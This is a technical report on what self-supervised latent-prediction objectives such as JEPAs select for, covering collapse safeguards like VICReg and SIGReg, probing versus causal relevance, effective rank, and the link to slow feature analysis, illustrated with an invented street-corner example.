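# What self-supervised predictive objectives select for when used to discover interpretable variables

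## What does it mean to find variables by predicting latents?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network to predict one part of unlabelled data from another, so the data supply the right answers. Engineers mostly use it to build general-purpose networks that later need only a few labels for a particular job, but it could also be used to discover variables. A network that predicts well has to carry information about whatever makes the data predictable, such as where an object is and how fast it moves, or what a text is about. If scientists could read those quantities off the trained network, they would have a list of variables for the system that nobody had to name in advance.

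In this report, a *variable* is a quantity of the system under study, whether or not any network represents it. Which variables a network learns to represent depends on its training objective, the score that training reduces. Many self-supervised objectives score predictions of raw data, such as missing pixels or the next word. A latent-prediction objective instead scores predictions of something the network itself computes, which makes it much harder to tell what the network will learn.

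### Encoder, predictor, target

The *encoder* is a network $f$ that turns an observation $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, the *latent*. Each entry of that vector is a *latent coordinate*. A *training pair* $(x, x')$ consists of two observations. The *predictor* is a second network $g$ that takes $f(x)$ and predicts $f(x')$, the *target*.

The pair can be any two related observations. In video, $x$ and $x'$ can be successive frames. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, Assran, Duval and colleagues get their pairs from single photographs. They take one context block covering 85 to 100 per cent of the picture and four target blocks covering 15 to 20 per cent each, then remove any overlap from the context so that it doesn't contain the content to be predicted. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) formulates the same method for text, where the hidden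 parts are tokens (words or pieces of words).

The general design goes back to Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University. LeCun (2022) made it the centrepiece of a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, under the name joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. His example is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road. The latents before and after the fork may hold the car's position, orientation and velocity, and leave out the trees along the road and the texture of the sidewalk. (LeCun also lets the predictor take an extra input that records which branch the car took. The simpler form without it is enough for most of what follows.)

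The discussion below uses an invented example in which a camera films a street corner and each observation is a short burst of frames. A ball rolls across the picture at a steady speed. A poster behind it differs from clip to clip but never changes within one. The sensor adds flicker, which is new random speckle in every frame. A traffic light turns red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now and stops if it is red. The light and the cyclist come from *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026), a study of what JEPAs select.

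These variables differ in how they relate to the future. The ball's next position follows from its present position and speed, and the poster's appearance doesn't change. The flicker carries no information about anything later. The light's next colour is random, but predicting what the cyclist will do next requires knowing the light's colour.

### Three losses

In the form that Levy and colleagues use, the JEPA loss is

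$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(x)) - f(x')\rVert^2 + \lambda\,R(f(x)).$$

The first term is the expected squared distance between the prediction and the target. In the second, $R$ discourages collapse and $\lambda$ is the weight on $R$. Without some safeguard like this, the encoder could map every observation to the same point and reach a prediction error of zero.

The encoder $f$ appears twice in the first term because it computes both the predictor's input and its target. Training can therefore lower the error either by improving the prediction or by making the target easier to predict. Suppose one latent coordinate tracks a speckle that flickers unpredictably. That coordinate adds its full variance to the error at every step. If the encoder stops computing it, the speckle disappears from both the input and the target, which removes that error.

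A *masked autoencoder* has no such exit. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide a random 75 per cent of an image's patches, run the encoder on the visible quarter, and pass the resulting latents to a *decoder*, a network that turns latents back into pixels. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert d(f(x_{\text{vis}}))_i - x_i\rVert^2,$$

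where $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true pixels of patch $i$, and $d$ the decoder. After training they throw the decoder away and keep the encoder.

The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts from somewhere else. Its usual input is an activation $h$, the vector that an already trained network, often a language model, computes at one of its layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, give the standard loss, which in the present notation reads

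$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert z\rVert_1\right], \qquad z = e(h).$$

Here $e$ is the SAE's own encoder, $z$ is a vector usually several times longer than $h$, and the columns of $D$ are directions of unit length. The penalty $\lVert z\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $z$, pushes most entries to zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Without the unit-length constraint, training could shrink $z$ and stretch $D$ to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser. One direction together with its activation value is a *dictionary feature*. To find out what a feature tracks, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) mentions two early examples, "Arabic text" and "citations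 in scientific papers".

The masked autoencoder and the SAE both reconstruct a target that is fixed before training starts. For the masked autoencoder, the target is the pixels of the hidden patches. For the SAE, it is $h$, which comes from a frozen network. If a variable accounts for much of the variation in the target, a model that ignores it will have a large reconstruction error, whether or not the variable interests us. A JEPA's target changes as the encoder learns. Assran and colleagues compute the target with a second copy of the encoder whose weights are a moving average of the first's, so the target changes more slowly but is still learned.

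### Why do without a decoder?

Raw data contain a lot of detail that nobody wants explained. On the street corner, the poster may fill most of the picture while the light takes up a handful of pixels, so a pixel loss gives the poster far more weight. An ordinary autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, can even lower its loss by storing the speckle. Meta AI made a similar criticism when it presented the model of Assran and colleagues, arguing that generative methods focus too much on irrelevant detail because they have to reproduce everything that is hidden, including what nobody could predict. The same worry applies to activations, because an SAE has to reconstruct the whole vector, including any parts that don't affect the model's output.

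Kaiming He and colleagues defend pixel reconstruction but grant part of the case against it. Images are so redundant that a model can often fill in a missing patch from its neighbours with little understanding of the scene, so they hide 75 per cent of each image, whereas the language model BERT typically hides 15 per cent of its text. They also note that a text decoder outputs words, which carry rich meaning, while an image decoder outputs pixels. The argument against decoders is therefore strongest for images and sensor data, and weaker for language.

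There is evidence that predicting latents instead of pixels matters. Assran and colleagues froze encoders of the same size and trained a linear classifier on each to name the object in a photograph. On ImageNet, the JEPA encoder reached 79.3 per cent accuracy and the masked autoencoder 77.2. On iNat18, a harder set of photographs of living things, they reached 47.6 and 32.9 per cent. But people had already chosen these object and species labels as important, so a scientist can't infer from a better score whether the encoder also kept variables that nobody thought to label.

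*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) argues that a latent is good if it preserves what its purpose requires and discards what interferes, so there is no single scale of quality for latents. On this account, reconstruction helps when the purpose requires geometry, but hurts when limited capacity goes to details irrelevant to action.

Dropping the decoder makes the latent harder to interpret. With a decoder, a researcher can change a latent coordinate, decode the result, and look at the image. Without one, researchers need another way to find out what the latent contains. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) attributes the difficulty of interpreting JEPAs to their architecture, which has no decoder.

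### Retained, readable, isolated

Researchers usually look for a variable in a latent by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts the variable's value from the latent while the encoder stays frozen. A variable is *retained* if a probe can recover its value. It is *linearly readable* if a linear probe can do so, using a weighted sum of the latent coordinates and, for a yes-or-no variable, comparing that sum with a threshold. It is *isolated* if it has its own latent coordinate or dictionary feature, unmixed with other variables. It is easy to show that a variable has one of these properties and then write as if it had another.

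Let $p$ be the ball's position and $\ell$ the light, with $\ell = 1$ for green and $-1$ for red. A latent with coordinates $p + \ell$ and $p - \ell$ isolates neither variable, but both are linearly readable, since half the sum of the coordinates is $p$ and half the difference is $\ell$. Now let $c$ be $1$ if the cyclist is riding and $-1$ if not, and take the coordinates $c$ and $c\ell$. Their product is $\ell$, so a probe that can multiply recovers the light perfectly. But with red and green equally likely at every step, neither coordinate is correlated with the light, and neither is any weighted sum of them.

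Existing measures score recoverability and isolation separately. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a set of scores that *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later applied to language models. Informativeness measures whether a variable can be recovered at all, and explicitness measures how simple a probe can be and still recover it. Two more scores measure isolation. Disentanglement is high when each feature predicts only one variable, and completeness is high when each variable is predicted by only one feature. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and trained SAEs on the activations of two language models. The features scored well on everything except completeness. Most responded to one variable, but a probe's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten features.

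The prediction term of a JEPA doesn't favour isolation either. *Social-JEPA* (2026) gives a short argument. Suppose an encoder $f$ and predictor $g$ have zero prediction error, so that $g(f(x)) = f(x')$. Then for any invertible matrix $A$, the encoder $Af$ and predictor $A \circ g \circ A^{-1}$ also have zero error, because the new prediction is $A\,g(f(x))$ and the new target is $A f(x')$. The new representation contains the same information, but $A$ can mix the original coordinates together.

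How much this matters depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher can check whether the light is retained only after thinking of it and labelling the clips with its colour. A researcher who doesn't know which variables to look for needs isolated coordinates, which can be examined one at a time to find out what each tracks. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on this basis. They accept that simpler methods have beaten SAEs at detecting concepts specified beforehand, but argue that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts.

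### From presence to relevance

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing *chance level*, the accuracy that guessing would achieve. For a light that is green half the time, chance level is 50 per cent. If the light were green nine times in ten, a probe that ignored the latent and always answered "green" would get 90 per cent. A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself. To check for this, Barez and colleagues describe a control task, in which the experimenter trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. If the probe gets 90 per cent on the light's colour and 85 on random labels, its accuracy on colour mostly reflects the probe's own ability to learn.

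That is an argument for simple probes, but a simple probe can miss a variable that is present, as the cyclist example shows. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a more expressive probe may give a better estimate of whether the information is present at all, while a linear probe tests only whether it is linearly decodable.

Even a well-controlled success doesn't show that the network uses the variable. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes. The network keeps a separate vector for each patch of the picture. They then used *activation patching*, which copies a patch's vector from a run on one image into a run on another, to test whether the answer shifts towards the first image's count. In the final layers, a linear probe on an object's patch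 read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching that vector did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count only weakly, yet moving one object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. These results come from one small network and twenty pairs of images, but they are enough to show that a probe being able to read a variable does not imply that the network uses it, or vice versa.

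*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The paper breaks a true-or-false probe down into SAE features and removes some of them from the model's activations. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output up to 27 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random features.

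These interventions come closer to measuring what we want from an explanation. The *explanatory relevance* of a variable is the degree to which changing it changes the behaviour we want to explain. If that behaviour happens at the street corner, we intervene there. The cyclist rides if we hold the light at green and stops if we hold it at red, but does the same as before if we swap the poster. Relevance is always relative to a behaviour, though, so the poster may matter most to someone explaining the average brightness of the picture.

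If the system under study is itself a network, the intervention happens inside it. Besides patching, Barez and colleagues describe *amnesic probing*, which takes the direction $w$ that a linear probe found and removes it from the activation,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and then measures how much worse the network performs. A large drop is evidence that the information mattered. No drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route.

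Prediction from recordings cannot replace any of this without further assumptions, a standard result of causal inference that Kim restates for latent world models. If the street corner also had a pedestrian signal wired to the same timer as the traffic light, that signal would forecast the cyclist exactly as well as the traffic light does, but forcing it to change would have no effect on the cyclist. A network trained only on recorded clips therefore cannot use prediction error to distinguish the signal that stops the cyclist from the one that does not.

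## What stops the representation from collapsing, and what does the safeguard select?

A JEPA without a safeguard can reach zero prediction error with a constant encoder, provided the predictor maps the constant latent $c$ to itself:

$$f(x) = c \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad g(c) = c,$$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(x)) - f(x')\rVert^2 = \lVert c - c\rVert^2 = 0.$$

Training can drift towards this solution gradually. If it shrinks every latent to 0.9 of its size and rescales the predictor to match, the error falls to 0.81 of what it was, although the predictions are no better.

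### Complete and dimensional collapse

In *complete collapse*, every input gets the same latent. In *dimensional collapse*, the latents differ but vary along only a few of the available dimensions. For example, all 128 coordinates might be multiples of the poster's brightness. *Video Representation Learning with Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Drozdov, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2024) treats complete collapse as the extreme case of dimensional collapse.

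The usual measure is *effective rank*. Stack the latents of many observations into a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_i$, which give the amount of spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, divide each by their sum to get shares $p_i$ and define

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

With four coordinates and singular values 1, 1, 1, 1, the effective rank is 4. With 1, 1, 0, 0, it is 2. With 7, 1, 1, 1, it is about 2.6, although the ordinary rank is still 4. Papers define effective rank differently, so their numbers may not be comparable. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which for centred latents are proportional to the squares of the singular values. By that definition, the last example has an effective rank of 1.3.

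The training loss is no substitute for this measurement. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained JEPAs on tabular data. In one group of runs, the standard model finished with a loss of 0.000, but its effective rank had fallen from 7.1 before training to 4.2, and a probe on its latents was 28 per cent accurate. With a modified predictor, the final loss was much higher, at 0.457, but the effective rank was 12.5 and the probe was 43 per cent accurate.

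### Negative pairs

One way to make a constant encoder expensive is to ask which of several candidates is the true partner of an observation. The InfoNCE loss, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced, does this. Write $z_i$ and $z_i'$ for the latents of a training pair and $z_j$ for those of unrelated observations, the *negatives*. In the version that Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, analyse, the loss for observation $i$ is

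$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{-\lVert z_i - z_i'\rVert^2/2}}{e^{-\lVert z_i - z_i'\rVert^2/2} + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2/2}}.$$

The loss falls when partners are close and negatives are far away. If the encoder is constant, all distances are zero and the fraction is $1/N$ for $N$ candidates. The loss is then $\log N$, the same as guessing uniformly among the candidates.

Negatives prevent complete collapse, but Jing and colleagues found that they don't prevent dimensional collapse. They trained SimCLR, an image method in which a pair consists of two distorted copies of one photograph, and found that some singular values of the 128-dimensional latents on which its loss acts had dropped to zero. Their linear analysis gives two causes. The encoder's weights shrink along any direction in which the distortions vary more than the photographs do. And in a network with more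 than one layer, each singular value of the weights grows in proportion to its own size, so the small ones grow more slowly than the large ones even when the distortions are mild.

### Stop-gradients and slow targets

Two image methods from 2020, BYOL and SimSiam, use no negatives. Both train a predictor to match a target latent and apply a *stop-gradient*, which means that training treats the target as fixed when it adjusts the encoder to reduce the error. In SimSiam, the same encoder computes both latents. In BYOL, the target comes from a moving-average copy of the encoder, as in the JEPA of Assran and colleagues. A constant encoder would still have zero error, and Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) wrote in *VICReg* that nobody clearly understood why these methods avoid that solution.

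In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) found an explanation in a simple linear case. The world has finitely many states, and $x$ and $y$ are successive states, written as one-hot vectors. The encoder is a matrix $\Phi$ with $k$ columns, so the latent of $x$ is $\Phi^\top x$. The predictor is a $k \times k$ matrix $P$, and the prediction error is $e = P^\top\Phi^\top x - \Phi^\top y$. They assume that $P$ is always the best predictor for the current encoder and that the encoder changes in infinitesimal steps.

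The best linear predictor leaves an error that is uncorrelated with its input, since otherwise it could use the correlation to improve. That is, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^\top x\, e^\top] = 0$. With the target held fixed, the encoder moves by $\dot\Phi = -2\,\mathbb{E}[x e^\top]P^\top$. Therefore

$$\Phi^\top\dot\Phi = -2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi^\top x\, e^\top]P^\top = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\Phi^\top\Phi = 0.$$

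The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ determines the lengths of the encoder's columns and the angles between them. Training changes neither, so the columns can't shrink to zero, and columns that start out different can't merge. A collapsed encoder would still predict perfectly, but training never moves towards one.

Without the stop-gradient, the gradient also flows through the target, and the same algebra gives $\frac{d}{dt}\Phi^\top\Phi = -4\,\mathbb{E}[ee^\top]$. The latents then shrink in exactly the directions where prediction fails.

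Tang and colleagues tested both ingredients on 100 randomly generated processes, with two encoder columns that started at right angles. Removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to the predictor made the columns begin to align. At ordinary learning rates the latents partly collapsed anyway, so the protection is weaker in practice than in the theorem.

The encoder can still rotate. When every transition is as likely as its reverse and all states are equally common, it tends to rotate towards the eigenvectors of the transition matrix with the largest absolute eigenvalues, which are the patterns that fade least from one step to the next, though it can get stuck before reaching them. One of these patterns has the same value in every state, so it carries no information, but it still counts towards the conserved total because $\Phi^\top\Phi$ doesn't subtract the mean.

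De Melo Costa and colleagues study a different moment, when the latents are close to zero, and ask which directions will grow. In their linear model, each direction has a ratio $\mu$ of growth to decay, and it grows away from zero only if $\mu > 1$. One factor of $\mu$ depends on how strongly the visible part of the input relates to the whole, and the other depends on the predictor. Starting with predictor weights ten times larger makes $\mu$ ten times smaller. Across 810 runs, the number of directions with $\mu > 1$ correlated strongly with the final effective rank on two datasets (about 0.91) and less strongly on a third (0.62).

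Their model also gives the slow target a smaller role than its reputation suggests. If the target encoder follows at speed $\beta$ and the decay is $\sigma$, the growth rate $r$ of a direction solves

$$r^2 + (\beta + \sigma)r + \beta\sigma(1-\mu) = 0,$$

which has a positive solution exactly when $\mu > 1$, whatever $\beta$ is. A slower target delays both collapse and learning without deciding between them. This holds for small latents in a linear model, so it doesn't prove that a slow target is dispensable in a large network.

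### Penalising the wrong spread directly

VICReg, the method of Bardes and colleagues, needs no stop-gradient. It adds two penalties on a batch of latents with $k$ coordinates:

$$v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_j)+\epsilon}\Big), \qquad c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(z_i,z_j)^2.$$

The variance penalty $v$ is positive whenever a coordinate's standard deviation falls below about 1, which excludes the constant encoder. It uses the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, because a penalty on the variance itself would have almost no gradient near collapse and so would do little to prevent it. The covariance penalty $c$ is positive whenever two coordinates are correlated, which excludes 128 copies of the poster's brightness. Drozdov and colleagues later applied both penalties to video, with a predictor that forecasts the latents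 of future frames.

Penalties that produce equal variances and zero correlations approximate *whitening*, and whitening constrains only the second moments of the distribution. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, aim for more. Their regularizer, SIGReg, pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so they test its shadows:

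1. Draw random directions of unit length, 256 by default in their code.
2. Project the batch of latents onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers $u_1,\dots,u_N$ per direction.
3. Compute the average of $e^{itu_n}$ for several values of $t$ and compare it with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the value for a standard Gaussian. This is the Epps–Pulley test of normality.
4. Average the discrepancies over all directions, and draw new directions at the next training step.

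If all the latents are zero, the average in step 3 is 1 for every $t$, far from the Gaussian curve. The method relies on a theorem that two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections are. In practice, a few directions per step are enough because they keep changing. In one test, using 16 new directions at each step worked better than using a fixed set of thousands. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) used SIGReg in a JEPA that predicts the latent of the next video frame. The number of directions hardly affected its performance, so the weight $\lambda$ was the only setting left to tune.

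The regularizer's weight still matters. In an experiment in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), a JEPA trained with SIGReg settled at a low effective rank because the regularizer's gradient was too weak relative to the gradient of the prediction error.

### The same amount of variation, different contents

None of these safeguards refers to the ball or the light. Suppose a system has twenty independent variables, each scaled to variance 1, and the latent has room for five. The covariance matrix is the same whichever five the encoder copies into the latent, and both VICReg penalties are practically zero. If the variables are Gaussian, the SIGReg penalty is also the same for every choice. The term $R(f(x))$ in the JEPA loss is then equal for all of them, so the prediction error determines which variables the latent encodes.

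Balestriero and LeCun prove that the isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution for unknown later tasks. Their comparison for linear probes doesn't show which features to include, however, because the two latents it compares contain the same features and differ only in how the variance is spread among them.

The safeguards share this indifference, but they differ in what can fill the representation's dimensions. Whitening is the easiest to satisfy without new information. *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Let $X$ be $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal probability, say for a ball on the left, in the centre or on the right. The coordinates $X$ and $|X|$ are uncorrelated, so after rescaling they count as two dimensions of variation, although the second is a function of the first. *Radial-VCReg* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) gives a continuous example, a cloud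 of points in the shape of an X. The cloud already has the right covariance matrix, so variance and covariance penalties don't change it, even though each coordinate determines the other's absolute value.

SIGReg detects both tricks. If a smooth encoder retains only two variables, its latents lie on a two-dimensional surface, however crumpled, so they can't fill out a ten-dimensional Gaussian. To lower the penalty much further, the encoder has to encode more variables. This helps if useful ones are still missing. Otherwise, the easiest new variation to encode may be the sensor's flicker, and the weight $\lambda$ then determines how much prediction error can rise in exchange for a lower penalty.

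SIGReg's Gaussian target also discourages encoding the light as a two-valued coordinate. A coordinate that is $1$ for green and $-1$ for red has variance 1 and no correlation with the ball, so it satisfies the whitening constraint. But its distribution is two spikes, which SIGReg penalises along that direction.

Going beyond whitening has so far improved accuracy only modestly. Kuang and colleagues added a penalty that makes the lengths of the latents match those of Gaussian vectors, which brings their distribution closer to Gaussian but not fully Gaussian. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 66.0 per cent with 512-dimensional latents, but only from 68.0 to 68.3 per cent with 2,048 dimensions.

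When negatives prevent collapse, the choice of negatives affects which variables the representation encodes. Picking the partner out of 256 candidates requires at most 8 bits of information. The poster differs from clip to clip but stays the same within one, so if the negatives come from other clips, the poster alone may identify the partner almost every time. The loss is then close to its minimum, and encoding the ball would barely reduce it. If the negatives came from the same clip, they would all share the poster, so encoding the ball would help identify the partner.

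### Moving the safeguard to the encoder

Many of these methods place a *projector*, a small extra network, between the encoder and the loss, and discard it after training. The safeguard acts on the projector's output, but researchers study the encoder's output. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reported that dimensional collapse occurs after the projector and not before it. Demirel and colleagues found the reverse in VICReg, LeJEPA and a related method, VISReg, where the projected latents had a high effective rank and the encoder's output had a lower one. A projector can compute $|X|$ from $X$, so its output can vary along two dimensions when the encoder's output varies along only one.

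Their remedy, SACReg, penalises the spectrum of the encoder's covariance matrix $\Sigma$ directly:

$$\text{SACReg} = \tfrac12\big[\lVert m\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \log\det(\Sigma + \varepsilon I) - k\big],$$

where $m$ is the mean latent and $\varepsilon$ a small constant for numerical stability. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, each eigenvalue $s$ of $\Sigma$ contributes $\tfrac12(s - \log s - 1)$. This is zero at $s = 1$ and grows without limit as $s$ approaches zero, whereas VICReg's variance penalty never exceeds 1 per coordinate before averaging. The full method, λ-JEPA, applies SACReg both before and after the projector.

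Demirel and colleagues average the latents of several distorted views of the same image before computing $\Sigma$. This largely cancels whatever differs only between views, so an encoder can't easily satisfy the penalty by recording the distortions. The experimenter therefore influences which content counts as variation by choosing how to group the data.

After 100 passes through ImageNet, the larger λ-JEPA reached 74.2 per cent accuracy with a linear probe, against 69.7 for LeJEPA and 70.3 for VISReg. Its average over eight other image datasets was 80.9, against 74.2 and 76.4. On Something-Something-v2, a video benchmark that depends on the order of events, it scored 48.3 after long training, against 40.4 for LeVJEPA, the video version of LeJEPA. But the same λ-JEPA was worse than LeVJEPA at naming objects in single ImageNet pictures, with 57.1 per cent against 61.0. Demirel and colleagues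 also added the encoder penalty to six existing methods, including SimCLR, BYOL and VICReg. Effective rank and nearest-neighbour classification accuracy rose in all six.

### What effective rank cannot detect

De Melo Costa and colleagues compared SIGReg with their own safeguard, ResidualPred, a predictor that starts out close to copying its input. They used short ImageNet runs of Assran and colleagues' JEPA.

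| Training | Effective rank | Linear-probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard JEPA | 107.2 | 25.2 |
| With SIGReg | 185.6 | 29.2 |
| With ResidualPred | 188.5 | 31.7 |
| With both | 206.7 | 32.2 |

Rank and accuracy rise together, but SIGReg and ResidualPred give almost the same rank and differ by 2.5 points in accuracy. The paper comparing them concludes that on images a high effective rank is necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. Garrido and colleagues concluded much the same after studying 110 models. When they trained VICReg with various settings and tested it on recognising types of car, the run with the highest rank did not perform best. They advise comparing ranks only between runs of the same method.

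A high effective rank does not show that an encoder has captured a particular variable, because effective rank depends only on the singular values of the centred latents. If an encoder replaces the light that stops the cyclist with an unrelated detail of the poster, scaled to the same variance and equally uncorrelated with the other coordinates, every singular value stays the same. Effective rank can therefore stay high throughout training even when the latents do not include the light.

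## Which variables win when each evolves on its own?

When the safeguard penalises every choice of variables equally, the prediction error determines which ones the encoder keeps. This is easiest to work out when the variables are independent, meaning each one's next value depends only on its own present value and on chance. That case excludes the traffic light and the cyclist, since one predicts the other, but it is enough to explain why JEPAs tend to pick up slow variables, and when they don't.

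### Slow feature analysis

Part of the answer is older than JEPAs. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, introduced a method (SFA for short) that searches for functions of a signal that change as little as possible over time. If $y_j(t)$ is the output of the $j$-th function, SFA minimises the average squared rate of change,

$$\Delta(y_j) = \langle \dot y_j^{\,2}\rangle_t,$$

while holding each output to mean zero, variance one and no correlation with the outputs before it. Like VICReg's penalties, these constraints exclude constant outputs and copies. *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) describes the purpose of the constraints as capturing meaningful variation without redundancy. Decorrelation turns out to be a weak guard against redundancy, as the duplicates below will show.

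SFA can't make a signal slow by averaging it over time. Creutzig and Sprekeler (2008) stress in *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle* that each function uses only the input at one instant, so its output can be slow only if the input contains something that varies slowly.

With frames instead of continuous time, the rate of change becomes the difference between successive values. For an output $y$ with unit variance and one-step correlation $r$,

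$$\mathbb{E}(y' - y)^2 = 1 + 1 - 2r = 2(1-r).$$

This is also the prediction error of a JEPA whose predictor does nothing, $g(z) = z$. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) points out that SFA's constraints amount to whitening, so SFA and a predictor-free JEPA with a whitening safeguard solve the same problem. LeJEPA itself has no predictor, so the comparison is realistic.

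### The transition operator

A flexible encoder can compute any function of the variables, such as the square of one or the product of two. We therefore need to rank functions, and the tool for this is the *transition operator* $T$, also known as the Koopman operator. It turns a function $h$ of the present state into the expected next value of that function:

$$(Th)(x) = \mathbb{E}[h(x')\mid x].$$

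The operator is linear in $h$ even when the system is nonlinear, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. An *eigenfunction* $\varphi$ satisfies $T\varphi = \nu\varphi$, so its expected next value is its present value times a fixed number $\nu$, the *eigenvalue*. Suppose the daylight at the street corner has $\nu = 0.99$ and is now one unit above average. It is then expected to be 0.99 units above average at the next step.

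If the system's statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time, the eigenfunctions are uncorrelated with each other and we can scale them to unit variance. Any function with mean zero and variance one is then a sum $h = \sum_k a_k\varphi_k$ with $\sum_k a_k^2 = 1$, and its correlation with its own next value is

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x)h(x')] = \sum_k a_k^2\,\nu_k.$$

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it is highest when all the weight falls on the eigenfunction with the largest eigenvalue. (The zero-mean constraint excludes the constant function, which has eigenvalue 1.) A second coordinate, uncorrelated with the first, can reach at most the second-largest eigenvalue, and so on. A latent with $k$ coordinates has the lowest error when it contains the $k$ eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues.

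In a JEPA, each coordinate may still be a mixture of these eigenfunctions. SFA extracts its outputs one at a time, which separates the eigenfunctions unless two eigenvalues are equal.

### What a predictor changes

Now let the predictor do some work. The best linear prediction of $y'$ from $y$ is $ay$ for some number $a$, with error

$$\mathbb{E}(ay - y')^2 = a^2 - 2ar + 1.$$

The error is lowest at $a = r$, where it equals $1 - r^2$. The sign of $r$ has disappeared.

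The street corner example now adds daylight, the crowding of the pavement and a warning lamp to the sensor's flicker, with all four quantities scaled to variance one. Daylight drifts slowly as clouds pass, and crowding drifts faster. The lamp switches between on and off at every observation. For now, we assume the encoder can only choose among these four quantities, without computing squares or products.

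| Quantity | One-step correlation $r$ | Cost without a predictor, $2(1-r)$ | Cost with the best linear predictor, $1-r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Crowding | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Flicker | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Warning lamp | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Adding a predictor moves the lamp from last place to first. Without a predictor, a two-coordinate latent keeps daylight and crowding, and the lamp has a higher loss than even pure noise. With a predictor, the latent keeps the lamp and daylight. Slowness and predictability are therefore different biases that agree only about variables whose correlation is positive. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes predictability as a relaxed form of slowness. This fits the table, because a variable that hardly changes is easy to predict by copying it, but a variable that changes completely at every step can also be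 easy to predict.

With several coordinates, the same calculation ranks eigenfunctions by $\nu^2$, so those with the largest absolute eigenvalues rank highest. Tang and colleagues' stop-gradient analysis used a different method and also pointed to these eigenvectors.

Creutzig and Sprekeler derived the quantity $1 - r^2$ from information theory. They looked for a summary of the present input that balances compression against information about the next input, where $\beta$ is the weight on information relative to compression. For Gaussian inputs, linear summaries and one-step prediction, a feature enters the summary once $\beta$ exceeds $1/r^2$. That threshold is 1.02 for a feature with daylight's correlation and 1.23 for one with crowding's, and flicker never enters. Their summaries also give more predictable features larger weights, whereas SFA gives every output the same variance.

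Information and squared error can still rank variables differently. The *predictive information* of a variable is the mutual information between its present and next values, which for a Gaussian variable is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$ bits. If daylight and crowding are Gaussian, they have about 2.8 and 1.2 bits. The lamp has only two states, so it can have at most 1 bit. But its prediction error is zero, so a loss that rescales every variable to unit variance and measures squared error will rank it first.

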